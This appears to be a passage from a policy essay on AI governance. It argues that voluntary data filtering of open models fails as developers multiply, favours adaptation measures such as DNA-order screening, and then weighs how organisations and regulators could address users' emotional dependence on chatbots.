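Filtering protects only the models it is applied to, and an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. If three developers publish capable models and each has an independent 90 percent chance of filtering properly, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one doesn't. With ten developers, the chance is 65 percent. Voluntary filtering therefore becomes less reliable as more developers publish capable models, even if each is as careful as before. A law could raise the 90 percent, but only for the developers it covers, and attackers can download models from other countries.

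Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) draw a similar conclusion about attempts to control which models exist. These attempts become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses as well as bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the damage a given ability does once it has spread. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, and hospitals could prepare for outbreaks. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

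Adaptation is slow and expensive, and most of the people who would have to pay for it have no connection with the developer. Filtering is worth doing even where it only delays an attacker, provided that someone uses the delay to adapt.

### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Knowledge is the hardest criterion here. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that heavy use is easy to confuse with addiction, that many things besides a chatbot affect a person's mental health, and that often only the company controls the data that could be used to tell these apart. Some users may also be getting support that they couldn't find elsewhere, and a strict limit on everyone's use could take it away.

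OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance suggest that training helps, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that long conversations, where dependence develops, can weaken its effect. The company also decides what the product is for. Coglianese and Crum recommend that social media regulators ask whether an algorithm simply maximises the time people spend, and the same question applies to a chatbot. If managers earn bonuses for longer sessions, engineers who train the model to encourage breaks will be working against that incentive.

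The organisation is therefore the best place to start. It can change its targets within weeks, and only it can follow the same users over months. But it has a financial reason not to examine this harm closely, so it needs outside pressure. A rule about planning suits this harm better than other kinds of rule, because results are hard to define and companion apps differ from general assistants. A fixed rule about crisis lines could still cover the clearest danger.

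It is harder to say who may decide how much dependence is too much. There is a strong case for legally protecting a 13-year-old from a product designed to be hard to leave, but an adult who prefers talking to a chatbot may reasonably object to a regulator judging how much is too much. For adults, a legislature could require companies to give independent researchers the data and let users switch off features that encourage longer sessions. Companies could still hide the switch in a menu, so the regulator should also ask how many people find it.
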